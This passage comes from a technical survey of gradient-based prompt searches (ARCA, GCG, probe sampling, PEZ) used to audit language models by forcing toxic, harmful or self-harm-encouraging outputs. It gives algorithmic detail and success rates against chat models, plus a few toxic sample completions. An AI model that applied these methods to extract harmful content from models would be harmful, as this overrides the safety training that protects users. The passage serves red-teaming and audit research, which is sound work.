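Without further constraints, ARCA often returned gibberish, since the target loss takes no account of how the prompt reads. Jones and colleagues used two remedies. One was a perplexity term, which they took from the work that introduced GBDA. For a prompt of m tokens it is

P(x) = (1/(m − 1)) · [log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)].

P(x) is the average log-probability that the model gives to each prompt token after the first. The search maximizes the target's log-probability plus λ·P(x), where λ is a weight. If λ is 0, how ordinary the prompt is doesn't affect its score. A larger λ favors more ordinary prompts, even if they make the target somewhat less probable. He and Glass used a similar penalty in 2018.

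The other remedy was to fix the beginning of the prompt and search only the tokens after it. Jones and colleagues used "She said", "Did you hear that", "LeBron James" and "Donald Trump" as fixed beginnings, and also ran searches without one. They combined each of these five options with λ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, for a total of 15 settings.

Some of the resulting prompts mentioned a nationality or a race and led to a demeaning completion. Others looked harmless but led to swearing. GPT-2 also completed "call bullies cattle bc" with "they are cowards", an accidental joke. Jones and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such prompts exist but not how common they are. Even these are mostly strings of loosely related words that few users would type.

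Prompts found for a larger model may be more readable even without any such constraint. Jones and colleagues took prompts that had forced two-token toxic comments from GPT-2 and GPT-J, 100 for each prompt length, and measured their perplexity with a version of GPT-3. Log perplexity was lower for the prompts for GPT-J, the larger model, at every length. The difference averaged 1.8 and ranged from 0.6 to 5.0 across lengths. A random sample of GPT-J's prompts included "try installing little" and "assassins set to", while GPT-2's included "taboola sexist overtly".

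"Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization" concluded that the prompts ARCA finds become more natural as models grow. Two models are weak evidence for this, especially since they came from different developers and had different training data. The samples also contained only successful prompts, and the search may have succeeded on different targets for each model.

### Trying the prompts on GPT-3

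An auditor who can reach a model only through an online interface can still run ARCA on an open model and try the prompts it finds on the closed one. Jones and colleagues tested this on the davinci-002 version of GPT-3, using 100 prompts chosen at random from the three-token prompts that had made GPT-2 produce two-token toxic comments.

GPT-3 produced the same first token for 50 of the 100 prompts, but the same two-token comment for only 4. Jones and colleagues read the outputs and judged 21 of them to be toxic. Some outputs used different words with a similar meaning. For example, after the same false statement about Barack Obama, one model wrote "child murderer" and the other "baby killer".

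Almost none of the prompts transferred if only exact matches count. The 21 toxic outputs are more useful to an auditor, who will seldom care about the exact wording of an insult, and Jones and colleagues took them as evidence that searches on GPT-2 can uncover failures in GPT-3. But they printed a random sample of GPT-2 prompts of this kind, and most already contained an insult or a swear word, so GPT-3 may just have continued in the same tone. A control group of unoptimized rude three-word phrases would have shown how many toxic completions to expect without a search.

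## ARCA with the output left free

A fixed target suits an auditor who knows exactly which text to look for. Often the auditor can only describe the text, for example as an insult that follows a polite prompt. With fixed targets, the auditor would have to guess the insult in advance, and many of the guesses might have no prompt that produces them. Jones and colleagues designed ARCA with this case in mind. It searches for the prompt and the output together.

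### The joint objective

The auditor first defines a score φ(x, o), which is high when prompt x and output o together show the unwanted behaviour. For toxic remarks about a celebrity, the score can reward a prompt that starts with the celebrity's name and contains nothing toxic, and an output that is toxic. The task is to

maximize φ(x, o) subject to f(x) = o,

where f(x) is again the greedy completion of x. Without the constraint, the best pair would be a harmless prompt followed by the most toxic words in the vocabulary, whether or not the model would ever produce them.

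The constraint has no useful derivative, so Jones and colleagues replace it with the log-probability of the output, as they do for a fixed target:

maximize φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

If the weight λ is too small, the search moves towards outputs that score well but that the model would not generate. If it is too large, the search favours probable, harmless text. ARCA updates each prompt token and then each output token, and repeats this until greedy decoding yields the output and φ exceeds a threshold, or until it runs out of iterations.

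A joint search can put a toxic word into the output first and then look for a prompt that leads to it. Since a prompt has only one greedy completion, a search could instead change the prompt alone and score that completion. But most swaps in the prompt would replace one harmless completion with another, which gives the search little guidance.

### The missing gradient

The log-probability of the output is a sum with one term per token, and output token oᵢ affects this sum in two ways. In term i it is the token to be predicted, and in every later term it is part of the context. HotFlip's estimate uses the derivative with respect to the token's embedding, which the network receives only as context. The gradient therefore reflects how the token affects the probability of later tokens, but not how probable the token itself is given the earlier ones. No tokens follow the last one, so the gradient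 of log p(o | x) with respect to its embedding is zero.

This makes AutoPrompt's shortlist nearly useless for output tokens. At the last position, its ranking depends on φ alone, so a search for toxic outputs shortlists the most toxic tokens in the vocabulary regardless of the prompt. Computing the exact objective for each candidate doesn't help if none of them could plausibly follow the preceding text.

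ARCA solves the problem by splitting the objective at the position it is updating. Let v be a candidate for output position i. By the chain rule, the objective with v in that position is the sum of two terms:

s_Aut(v) = λ log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v | x)

s_Lin(v) = φ(x, o with v at position i) + λ log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v)

The first term, the autoregressive term, is zero for a prompt token. For an output token, one forward pass over the prompt and the earlier output tokens gives the probability of every possible next token, so ARCA can compute this term exactly for the whole vocabulary. Computing the second term exactly would take a separate forward pass for each candidate, so ARCA approximates it linearly, averaging gradients over random tokens as in the fixed-target search. ARCA then ranks the vocabulary by the sum of the two terms and computes the full objective for the best candidates.

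### One update with numbers

Suppose the prompt is "He is a" and the output has two tokens. The second is currently "liar", and the search is choosing the first. This small example has four candidates, the search can check two of them exactly, and λ is 1. The toxicity score in the table is the logarithm of each candidate's probability of being toxic. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Toxicity score | log p(candidate) | Estimated log p("liar") | Sum without log p(candidate) | ARCA's sum | True objective |
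|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | −4 | −5 | −2 | −6 | −11 | −10 |
| dirty | −1 | −6 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −11.5 |
| idiot | −0.1 | −12 | −2 | −2.1 | −14.1 | −18.1 |
| scum | −0.2 | −11 | −2.5 | −2.7 | −13.7 | −16.2 |

An ordinary gradient search ranks by the fifth column and shortlists "idiot" and "scum", neither of which fits after "a". ARCA adds the candidate's exact log-probability and shortlists "dirty" and "born". The linear estimate ranks "dirty" first, but "liar" is more probable after "born" than estimated, so the exact check selects "born".

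No tokens follow the second output token, so the linear term at that position contains only the toxicity score. ARCA can look this score up, so its ranking there is exact.

The pair is not yet a solution. "Born liar" has a log-probability of −6 after this prompt, which is a probability of about 1 in 400, and greedy decoding would almost certainly start with a different word. Later updates have to find either a prompt that makes this output more likely or a different output.

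### Harmless prompts with toxic outputs

Jones and colleagues first used the joint search to find harmless prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-J complete with something toxic. They took the probability t(v) that each token v is toxic from a classifier based on BERT, and defined the score as

φ(x, o) = Σᵢ log(1 − t(xᵢ)) + Σⱼ log t(oⱼ).

A run succeeded if greedy decoding from the prompt produced the output, every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01, and at least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5. The prompt was one token shorter than the output, the same length, or one token longer. Success rates were averages over 200 random restarts.

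ARCA found valid pairs on both models at every combination of lengths, and AutoPrompt never found one. With no successes in 200 runs, AutoPrompt's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, but the difference between the methods is far larger than with fixed targets. Jones and colleagues attribute this difference to ARCA's autoregressive term. ARCA also averages its gradients, but this is unlikely to explain AutoPrompt's complete failure, because AutoPrompt had forced many fixed targets without averaging. Running ARCA without the autoregressive term would have settled whether that term was responsible.

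To get more readable results, they added the perplexity term and fixed the beginning of the prompt to phrases such as "Elon Musk has a". This produced hundreds of prompts that GPT-2 completed with toxic statements about celebrities. For example, it completed "Donald Trump is a disrespectful systematically" with "racist bully". That prompt is not harmless, and neither are several others with phrases such as "suspected underage". A score that adds up separate words cannot detect the start of an accusation in such a phrase, because no single word is abusive.

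### Why the score went word by word

When Jones and colleagues tried neural toxicity classifiers in the objective, the search found prompt-output pairs that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they were looking for. This happened even though a classifier that reads the whole output would seem to judge toxicity better than a sum over words.

This is a predictable result of searching hard for a high score. With three prompt tokens and three output tokens, one run can rank the whole vocabulary 300 times and compute exact scores for 9,600 candidates. If the classifier wrongly gives an odd string a high score, that string is as good a solution as a real insult, and it may be easier to find. HotFlip used the same gradient estimate to mislead classifiers.

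Scoring each word separately avoids the errors that come from unusual combinations. It also takes little compute, because the search can look up every token's score in a table. But the scores do not depend on context. The appendix of further toxic completions includes "black hole", "bull elephant" and "metal body", presumably because one of the words in each scores as highly toxic by itself.

Jones and colleagues argue that false positives do little harm in an audit, as long as the search also finds real failures. A deployed filter that used the same score would block harmless text and let through any failure the score missed, whereas an audit can reveal a whole class of failures even if the score detects only some of them. This argument holds if a person reads the results. The reported success rates count false positives as successes, so they can overstate how often the search finds toxic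 text.

### French and German prompts with English outputs

The second experiment looked for French or German prompts that GPT-2 completes in English. The score had the same form and used word probabilities from FastText, a program that identifies 176 languages. A run succeeded if greedy decoding produced the output, the prompt's tokens averaged a probability above 0.5 of being French or German, and the output's tokens averaged above 0.5 for English. Prompts and outputs were equally long, and there were again 200 restarts.

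ARCA found some pairs at every length, but AutoPrompt found none. ARCA failed more often than in the toxicity experiment. Jones and colleagues suspect this is because a change of language is harder to produce.

The pairs are weak evidence that GPT-2 switches languages. One featured French prompt, "faire affluent lieu versdu", led to "is of the poor". "Affluent" and "lieu" are also English words, as are "tenant", "chef" and "latitude", which recur throughout the list of French prompts. Some of the shortest pairs are plainly English. "Pour" led to "the water", "dont" led to "know what", and "trop" led to "ical cycl", which together begin "tropical cyclone". Among the German prompts, "tore von Rom Bei" led to "to the ground", which continues the English verb "tore". The search found words that FastText labelled as French or German but that GPT-2 could continue as English. Penalizing prompt words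 that are common in English would have ruled out many of these pairs.

This kind of error cannot occur with a fixed target, because the search succeeds only if the output matches the target string. When the output is free, the search can abandon a text that no prompt will produce and can find failures the auditor had not thought of, but the quality of the result depends on how well the score captures what the auditor is looking for. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), which trains a model to write the prompts, similarly distinguishes eliciting an exact string from eliciting any response that meets a written description.

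### Later searches over prompts and outputs

Some later work uses ARCA but fixes the output again. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses it to reconstruct a prompt from a known output, and the general definition by Ben-Tov and Sharif also takes the target as given. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (2026) distinguishes its search, which changes only the prompt, from audits that search over both the prompt and the output.

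*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) leaves the output free but searches only over prompts, looking for the one whose sampled continuations have the highest expected score. The method draws samples from the model once, without a prompt, and can then optimize for any number of scores without running the network again. It was tested on small transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes, where a prompt is evidence about which process is generating the sequence. It did much better than GCG with six-token prompts on one of the two models, but GCG was competitive or better on the other.

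Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, optimize both sides of a conversation, though without gradients. One language model plays the user and revises its strategy after seeing how a judge, also a language model, scored earlier conversations. The audited model's replies come from a modified distribution. At each step the method takes the model's ordinary probability p for every token and its probability q under added instructions to show the behaviour, and samples from the softmax of

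log p + β log q.

This resembles ARCA's objective. The first term keeps the reply plausible for the unmodified model, and the second replaces the auditing score. The method also excludes tokens whose ordinary probability is below a set minimum. But it does not require greedy decoding to produce the reply, so the model might give the replies it finds but won't necessarily do so every time.

The main test audited Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026, for encouraging self-harm. The table gives the judge's average score over 100 conversations as a percentage of the maximum.

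| Method | What it optimizes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several ordinary samples | Neither side | 51.0 |
| Beam search | User's messages | 31.7 |
| Beam search | Model's replies | 51.3 |
| Revised strategy | User's messages | 66.2 |
| Modified distribution | Model's replies | 99.5 |
| Revised strategy and modified distribution | Both | 100.0 |

Almost all of the gain came from changing the output, which fits Jones and colleagues' argument for changing it directly. The comparison between the two beam searches is less clear because they used different objectives. The replies remained plausible. The geometric mean of their token probabilities under the unmodified model was 40.0 per cent with the combined method and 27.5 per cent with ordinary sampling. Across four models and eight behaviours, the combined method scored higher than ordinary sampling in 30 of 32 cases.

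The judge both selected and scored the conversations, so these results could have the same problem as with the toxicity classifier. Skapars and Manino had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rescore the conversations, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the method merely exploited one judge's errors, although the two models may share some of them.

### When the search finds nothing

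As with a fixed target, a joint search that finds nothing does not show that the model is safe. In the toxicity experiment, AutoPrompt found nothing in either model, while ARCA found pairs in both. In a newer example from Skapars and Manino, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B under ordinary sampling on three behaviours, including self-harm encouragement and dangerous medical advice. Under the stronger search, the two models were equally unsafe.

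A joint search can also miss a model failure because the score does not capture it, or because the failure needs a longer prompt or output than the search allows. ARCA fixes both lengths in advance.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model ranks a rare token first, using cases where the answer was known. They ran three very small transformers on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions, then chose output tokens that the models ranked first for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to be useful. Two of the methods searched for inputs that produce the token, one of them using swaps adapted from GCG.

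These searches generally gave better estimates than methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity. But when a search finds no suitable input, its estimate of the probability is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that this often happens with the rarest tokens, even though every token in the test is known to occur. Extrapolation can give a positive estimate without finding an example, but it relies on assumptions about the activity that may be wrong. Wu and Hilton conclude that stronger guarantees about a model's worst behaviour will need new methods.

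Even a complete search over greedy completions would miss other outputs the model can produce when sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models, when sampled repeatedly, gave harmful responses to many queries without any adversarial prompt.

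## GCG and whole sentences from 7-billion-parameter chat models

A few months after Jones and colleagues released ARCA, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to force whole sentences from two 7-billion-parameter chat models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is the same as AutoPrompt except that it tests replacement tokens without first choosing which position in the prompt to change. Their success rates date from 2023, and the speed measurements by Zhao and colleagues date from 2024. Developers have since replaced both models, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

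### One step of the search

GCG starts from a prompt of fixed length and repeats the following step:

1. Run the model on the prompt followed by the target, and compute the token gradient at every prompt position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Build B candidates. For each one, copy the current prompt, pick a position at random, and put in a random token from that position's shortlist.
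4. Compute the true target loss of all B candidates.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new prompt.

Zou and colleagues used k = 256 and B = 512. With a 20-token prompt, the shortlists together hold 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them.

One backward pass computes the derivative with respect to every input vector, so making shortlists for twenty positions takes no more passes through the network than making one. GCG uses the gradient only to rank tokens within a position, and compares swaps at different positions by their true losses.

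Step 5 does not compare the best candidate with the current prompt, so the loss goes up if every candidate is worse. This lets the search leave a prompt that no available swap would improve, but the next step may return to it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which used GCG to look for short replies that a scoring model rates very high or very low, reports such loops in searches over two to five tokens, probably because short prompts offer few swaps. With two positions and k = 256, there are 512 possible swaps, and a batch of 512 random draws includes about 63 per cent of them, so it will often include the swap that undoes the previous step. With 20 positions, a batch includes less than 10 per cent of the possible swaps.

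### Leaving the position open

AutoPrompt tests a batch of replacements for the token at one position, so if that token is already good, the whole batch may contain no improvement. GCG instead spreads its batch over all positions.

Suppose that ten of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps would lower the loss, five at each of two positions. AutoPrompt has a one in ten chance of picking one of those positions, and otherwise it finds nothing, however many tokens it tests. GCG's 512 random draws have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten swaps. If the ten were at ten different positions, AutoPrompt's chance of finding one would rise to 50 per cent, and GCG's would still be 63 per cent. GCG's advantage is therefore largest when only a few positions have useful swaps left, which is probably common late in a search.

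GCG can also choose the best of several improvements at different positions, while AutoPrompt can only choose among replacements at one position in each step. At an equal batch size, the two methods need nearly the same computation per step, and Zou and colleagues were surprised by how much better GCG performed.

Part of GCG's lead over AutoPrompt may come from the settings, though. Both methods used a batch of 512 and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. If this version of AutoPrompt drew its batch at random from one position's shortlist, as GCG does from the shortlists of all twenty positions, it tested only about 221 different candidates per step, compared with about 487 for GCG, because more of its draws were repeats. A longer shortlist for AutoPrompt would have removed this handicap.

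Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA that covers all positions might do even better. It would take much more computation, because ARCA puts its 32 random tokens into one position at a time. Doing this for 20 positions would require 640 gradients per step instead of one.

### How well the gradient ranks tokens

GCG draws at random from each shortlist instead of testing the top-ranked tokens first. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) provide evidence in *ADAPT* that this loses little. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a given feature in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. A feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that responds to some pattern in the text.

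For each of 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues revisited the prompts from two earlier GCG runs. At each prompt, they tried 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded the rank of every swap that helped. Helpful swaps were almost equally common across these ranks, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When they drew replacements from the whole vocabulary instead, tokens with better gradient ranks helped more often.

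The gradient is therefore useful for roughly sorting the vocabulary, but the order within the shortlist is mostly noise, apart from an occasional very good token near the top. The gradient also systematically undervalued some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. These results are for searches that target the activity of features, and the ranking may be better or worse when the target is a fixed text. Ben-Tov and Sharif, who searched for prompts that force a target reply, found that a later variant of GCG did about as well as the original even when random numbers replaced the gradient.

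GCG relies heavily on random choices, so two runs from the same prompt can produce very different results. Cardoso and colleagues repeated runs from identical starting prompts, and the median gap between the best and worst results was a fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text. Starting from a prompt that the model had generated led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62 per cent of comparisons. *Prompts have evil twins* also adds warm starts to GCG, which begin the search from a prompt that is already partly suitable.

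### A hundred fixed strings

To test exact control of the output, Zou and colleagues compiled 500 statements that chat models are not supposed to write. The statements were 3 to 44 tokens long, with a mean of 16. The researchers used the first 100 as targets and ran one search for each target on each model. Each search optimized a 20-token prompt that formed the user's entire message, inside the model's usual chat format. A search ran for 500 steps and succeeded only if the model's output was the exact target string.

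The models were Vicuna-7B, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA, and PEZ, a 2023 method that optimizes continuous vectors and projects them onto real tokens. The table gives the percentage of exact matches and the average loss on the target.

| Method | Vicuna, matches | Vicuna, loss | LLaMA-2, matches | LLaMA-2, loss |
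|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 2.9 | 0 | 5.0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| GCG | 88 | 0.1 | 57 | 0.3 |

Zou and colleagues give GCG's rate on LLaMA-2 as 55 per cent in one passage, but as 57 per cent in their table and their summary of the results. The later comparison by Zhao and colleagues also gives 57, so 55 is probably a slip. The difference doesn't matter, because the margin of error with 100 targets is about ten points either way.

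The losses are almost certainly averages per target token. If 2.3 were the loss for a whole target, PEZ's prompts would typically have given the target a 10 per cent probability, and greedy decoding would surely have produced at least a few of the hundred targets.

Exact match is a strict test for a long target because differences in per-token probability compound. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt's loss of 0.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.61 per token, and GCG's loss of 0.1 to 0.90. Over 16 tokens, the whole target has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 with AutoPrompt and 1 in 5 with GCG. Many of AutoPrompt's failures may have been only a token or two away from a match. PEZ was much further off, with a typical probability of 0.10 per token on Vicuna and 0.01 on LLaMA-2.

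Only AutoPrompt used roughly as much computation as GCG. For PEZ and GBDA, Zou and colleagues optimized 16 prompts in parallel and kept the best. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each step used the equivalent of 48 forward passes, compared with 515 for GCG. PEZ and GBDA might have done better with ten times the computation, but their losses were so high that exact matches would probably still have been rare.

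GCG had higher success rates than ARCA, which succeeded less than half the time even on three-token targets. But GCG's prompts were more than twice as long as ARCA's longest, and it tested 256,000 candidates per run, at least twenty times as many as ARCA. GCG also has no rule against copying the target into the prompt, and a 20-token prompt is long enough to contain an average target. Some of the matches may therefore be copies, though even these would reveal a gap in the safety training.

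LLaMA-2 was harder to force than Vicuna with every method that succeeded at all. The two models have the same number of parameters, so size alone is a poor predictor of success. Success rates on such statements also don't carry over to ordinary passages of text, which other researchers later used to test GCG.

### The cost of a step

A standard approximation puts a forward pass at two FLOP per parameter for each token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. A candidate consists of 20 prompt tokens and on average 16 target tokens, plus a few for the chat format, or about 40 in all. Testing a batch on a model with seven billion parameters then takes

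512 × 40 × 2 × 7 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP,

and 500 steps take about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The gradient is equivalent to only 3 of the 515 forward passes in a step, or 0.6 per cent of the total.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much compute GCG used when they repeated the search on the same kind of strings. A step took 1.98 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on LLaMA-2, about two thirds of the estimate, and 0.97 × 10¹⁴ on Vicuna, about one third. The two models are the same size, so the difference presumably comes from how much text the network processed with each candidate. Ben-Tov and Sharif put one run of the original GCG at roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the models they tested, which had 8 to 26 billion parameters. This agrees reasonably well with 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for a smaller model.

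On one A100 data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, each GCG step took 8.9 seconds on LLaMA-2 and 4.1 seconds on Vicuna. At that speed, a full run of 500 steps on LLaMA-2 takes 74 minutes, and a hundred targets take more than five days. ARCA had taken seconds per target on smaller models.

### Screening candidates with a smaller model

To save time, a search has to send fewer candidates through the large model. Zhao and colleagues do this with probe sampling, in which a much smaller draft model discards most of the batch. In their main experiments the draft model was the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After GCG has built its 512 candidates, a step continues as follows:

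1. Compute the loss of all 512 candidates with the draft model.
2. Meanwhile, compute the true loss of 32 randomly chosen candidates, the probe set, with the large model.
3. Rank the probe set by each model's losses and compute α, a measure of how well the two rankings agree.
4. Keep the 64 × (1 − α) candidates with the lowest draft loss, but at least one.
5. Compute the true loss of these candidates with the large model, and choose the best from them and the probe set.

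With GPT-2 as the draft model, α averaged 0.45. At that value the method keeps 35 candidates, so the large model tests at most 67 instead of 512.

If the rankings agree perfectly, one candidate is enough. If they are unrelated and α is 0, the method keeps 64 candidates that are in effect chosen at random, and the step becomes an ordinary GCG step with a batch of at most 96. A bad draft model can make the search miss a good candidate, but the method always picks the winner by the large model's loss.

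The table gives the results on strings. Zhao and colleagues also combined probe sampling with simulated annealing, an old technique in which a search sometimes accepts a worse solution, but less often as it proceeds.

| Model and method | Seconds per step | FLOP per step (10¹²) | Success, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 4.1 | 97.3 | 88 |
| Vicuna, annealing only | 1.5 | 38.5 | 89 |
| Vicuna, probe sampling | 1.7 | 42.4 | 91 |
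| Vicuna, both | 1.1 | 27.8 | 93 |
| LLaMA-2, GCG | 8.9 | 198.4 | 57 |
| LLaMA-2, annealing only | 2.4 | 39.7 | 55 |
| LLaMA-2, probe sampling | 2.2 | 43.8 | 69 |
| LLaMA-2, both | 1.4 | 31.2 | 64 |

On LLaMA-2, probe sampling made a step 4.1 times faster, and combining it with annealing made a step 6.3 times faster. With both, a run of 500 steps takes about 12 minutes instead of 74. Annealing alone saved nearly as much time as probe sampling on LLaMA-2 and slightly more on Vicuna. Probe sampling also made AutoPrompt 1.8 times faster in a search for prompts that make RoBERTa classify film reviews, with almost no change in accuracy.

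The success rates are harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues define success as a reply without typical refusal phrases, which doesn't test whether the model produced a fixed string. They may have required an exact match for strings, since their rates for plain GCG are identical to those of Zou and colleagues.

They attribute the higher success rates with probe sampling to randomness, which may help a greedy search escape dead ends. One of their side tests contradicts this. On the looser task used in these tests, plain GCG succeeded in 66 per cent of cases and probe sampling in 85 per cent. When they enlarged the probe set to all 512 candidates, the large model tested the entire batch and chose the best, exactly as in plain GCG, yet the success rate was 87 per cent. Screening cannot explain that gain over plain GCG, so it must come from chance or some other difference between the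 two programs. The same doubt applies to the rise from 57 to 69 per cent on LLaMA-2's strings, but not to the speed-up, which comes from the large model testing fewer candidates.

The agreement score itself is ambiguous. Zhao and colleagues call α Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. But the formula they print has a factor of 3 where Spearman's has 6. For a probe set of k candidates whose ranks differ by dᵢ, it is

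α = 1 − 3 Σ dᵢ² / (k(k² − 1)).

Unrelated rankings score about 0.5 by this formula, so an average of 0.45 would mean that GPT-2's ranking was useless. A score of 0.45 by the usual formula would mean moderate agreement, which is more likely the case here because the published code calls the standard function.

A higher average agreement score (α) did not mean a better draft model. In the side tests, Flan-T5 had the highest α, 0.61, but the lowest success rate, 57 per cent. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of LLaMA-2, had the lowest α, 0.35, and the highest success rate, 91 per cent. This may be because α measures agreement over the whole probe set, while the search depends only on the best few candidates. Two models can rank the same swaps as the worst but different swaps as the best, and a high α then makes the method discard more candidates when it should keep more.

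Adjusting the number of candidates at every step based on α also helped little. Always keeping 64 gave a success rate of 81 per cent at 3.0 seconds per step, compared with 85 per cent at 2.6 seconds for the adaptive version. Plain GCG took 9.2 seconds in the same tests, so most of the time saved came from sending fewer candidates to the large model.

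## PEZ and the projection of continuous embeddings onto tokens

More than 99 per cent of GCG's computation goes to testing candidates. Gradient descent in the continuous space of embeddings has no candidates to test and takes only one forward and one backward pass per step. It optimizes a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that can take any value, whether or not they match the embeddings of real tokens. Soft prompts are therefore easy to optimize, but they correspond to no text, so nobody can type one into a chat window.

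PEZ (2023) and GBDA (2021) are designed to use gradient steps that take little compute and still end with real tokens. Neither method made the model produce any of the 100 fixed strings on which Zou and colleagues tested GCG.

### How much text one free vector can force

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put a single vector in front of a text and adjusted it to lower the target loss, leaving the model unchanged. They tried longer and longer texts, and counted a length as reached if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier ones, so a few errors may remain at the longest lengths. The table lists the longest texts from old books, the longest sequences of random words, and the number of bits by which the vector lowered the target loss on the book texts.

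| Model | Book text, tokens | Random words, tokens | Reduction in loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 |

The models had not memorized these texts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vector could reproduce passages as long from fan fiction that postdates the models as from the books. It also lowered the loss on random words by nearly as many bits (4,541). The random sequences it could reproduce were shorter only because the model can't predict any of their words without the vector.

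Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each real token conveys at most 17 bits, and conveying 4,866 bits would take at least 287 real tokens. The optimization took at most 20 minutes on one A100 graphics card, whereas a full GCG run for a target of about 16 tokens took 74 minutes on the same type of card.

Several free vectors can force even longer texts. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive an upper limit from the fact that computers store numbers with finite precision. If the model cannot distinguish inputs less than ε apart, and the embeddings have d dimensions and lie within a radius r, then a prompt of m vectors can lead to at most

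(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. The logarithm of this number is proportional to m, and so is the length up to which every text could be reachable. With real tokens the same count gives |V|^m outputs, so m tokens can at best reach every text of m tokens.

Each free vector can make the model produce far more than one token, though fewer than the limit allows. For Pythia-1B, Meyer and colleagues found that each additional vector added about 137 tokens to the length at which the search still succeeded on half of the texts. Across seven models, their tightest limits were 4.6 to 10.8 times the gains they measured.

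### Why rounding destroys the effect

After projection onto the nearest token embedding, a one-vector prompt for Llama-3.1-8B has only 128,256 possible values and at most as many greedy completions. Projection therefore loses nearly everything the vector encoded, as would any other rule for rounding it to a single token.

This counting argument does not apply to the targets in GCG's test, because with a vocabulary of this size, twenty real tokens can convey up to 340 bits and a target of 16 tokens needs no more than 272. Yet rounding fails in such cases too. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) optimized 20 free vectors, placed after an English request, to make the model answer in German. The vectors succeeded on 97 per cent of 30 requests with Gemma-2-2B and 93 per cent with Qwen3-1.7B. When Akar replaced each vector with the nearest token, the model gave no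 German answers. A GCG-style search for 20 real tokens, with the same objective and settings, succeeded on 53 and 80 per cent of the requests, so suitable token sequences existed for many of them, but rounding did not find them.

One reason is the shape of the set of vectors that work. Kuratov and colleagues repeated their optimization from different random starting points on passages of 64 tokens. Vectors for the same passage pointed in different directions, and were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. In every case they examined, the model made errors somewhere on the straight line between two working vectors. A step from one solution towards another can therefore break it, and there is even less reason to expect a step towards the nearest token to preserve it.

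The set may be less fragmented than this suggests. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, by Mezentsev and Oseledets, studies models that produce a whole text from such vectors in a single forward pass. It reports that the solutions for a text form a connected but non-convex set, so a curved path can join two solutions where a straight one fails. This result concerns a different way of generating text, and it gives no reason to expect a token inside the set.

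In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the tokens nearest to a soft prompt can have little to do with what the prompt does. They optimized soft prompts that made GPT-2 classify texts, and added a penalty for the squared distance from the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, which were either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. For film reviews, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent on average, while rounding each embedding to its nearest token returned the unrelated text almost word for word. With prompts of only four tokens, matching the unrelated text without losing accuracy was much harder.

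So some vectors that round to a given text behave quite differently from the text itself. Khashabi and colleagues searched for these vectors deliberately, so their experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary soft prompt rounds to something useless. Akar's zero and the earlier zero from He and Glass are more direct evidence on that question.

### How PEZ works

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keep free vectors throughout the search but only ever run the model on real tokens. Their method, PEZ, works as follows:

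1. Take the embeddings of random tokens as the initial free vectors.
2. Project each free vector onto the nearest token embedding.
3. Run the model on the projected tokens, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings.
4. Multiply this gradient by the step size and subtract the result from the free vectors, leaving them unrounded.
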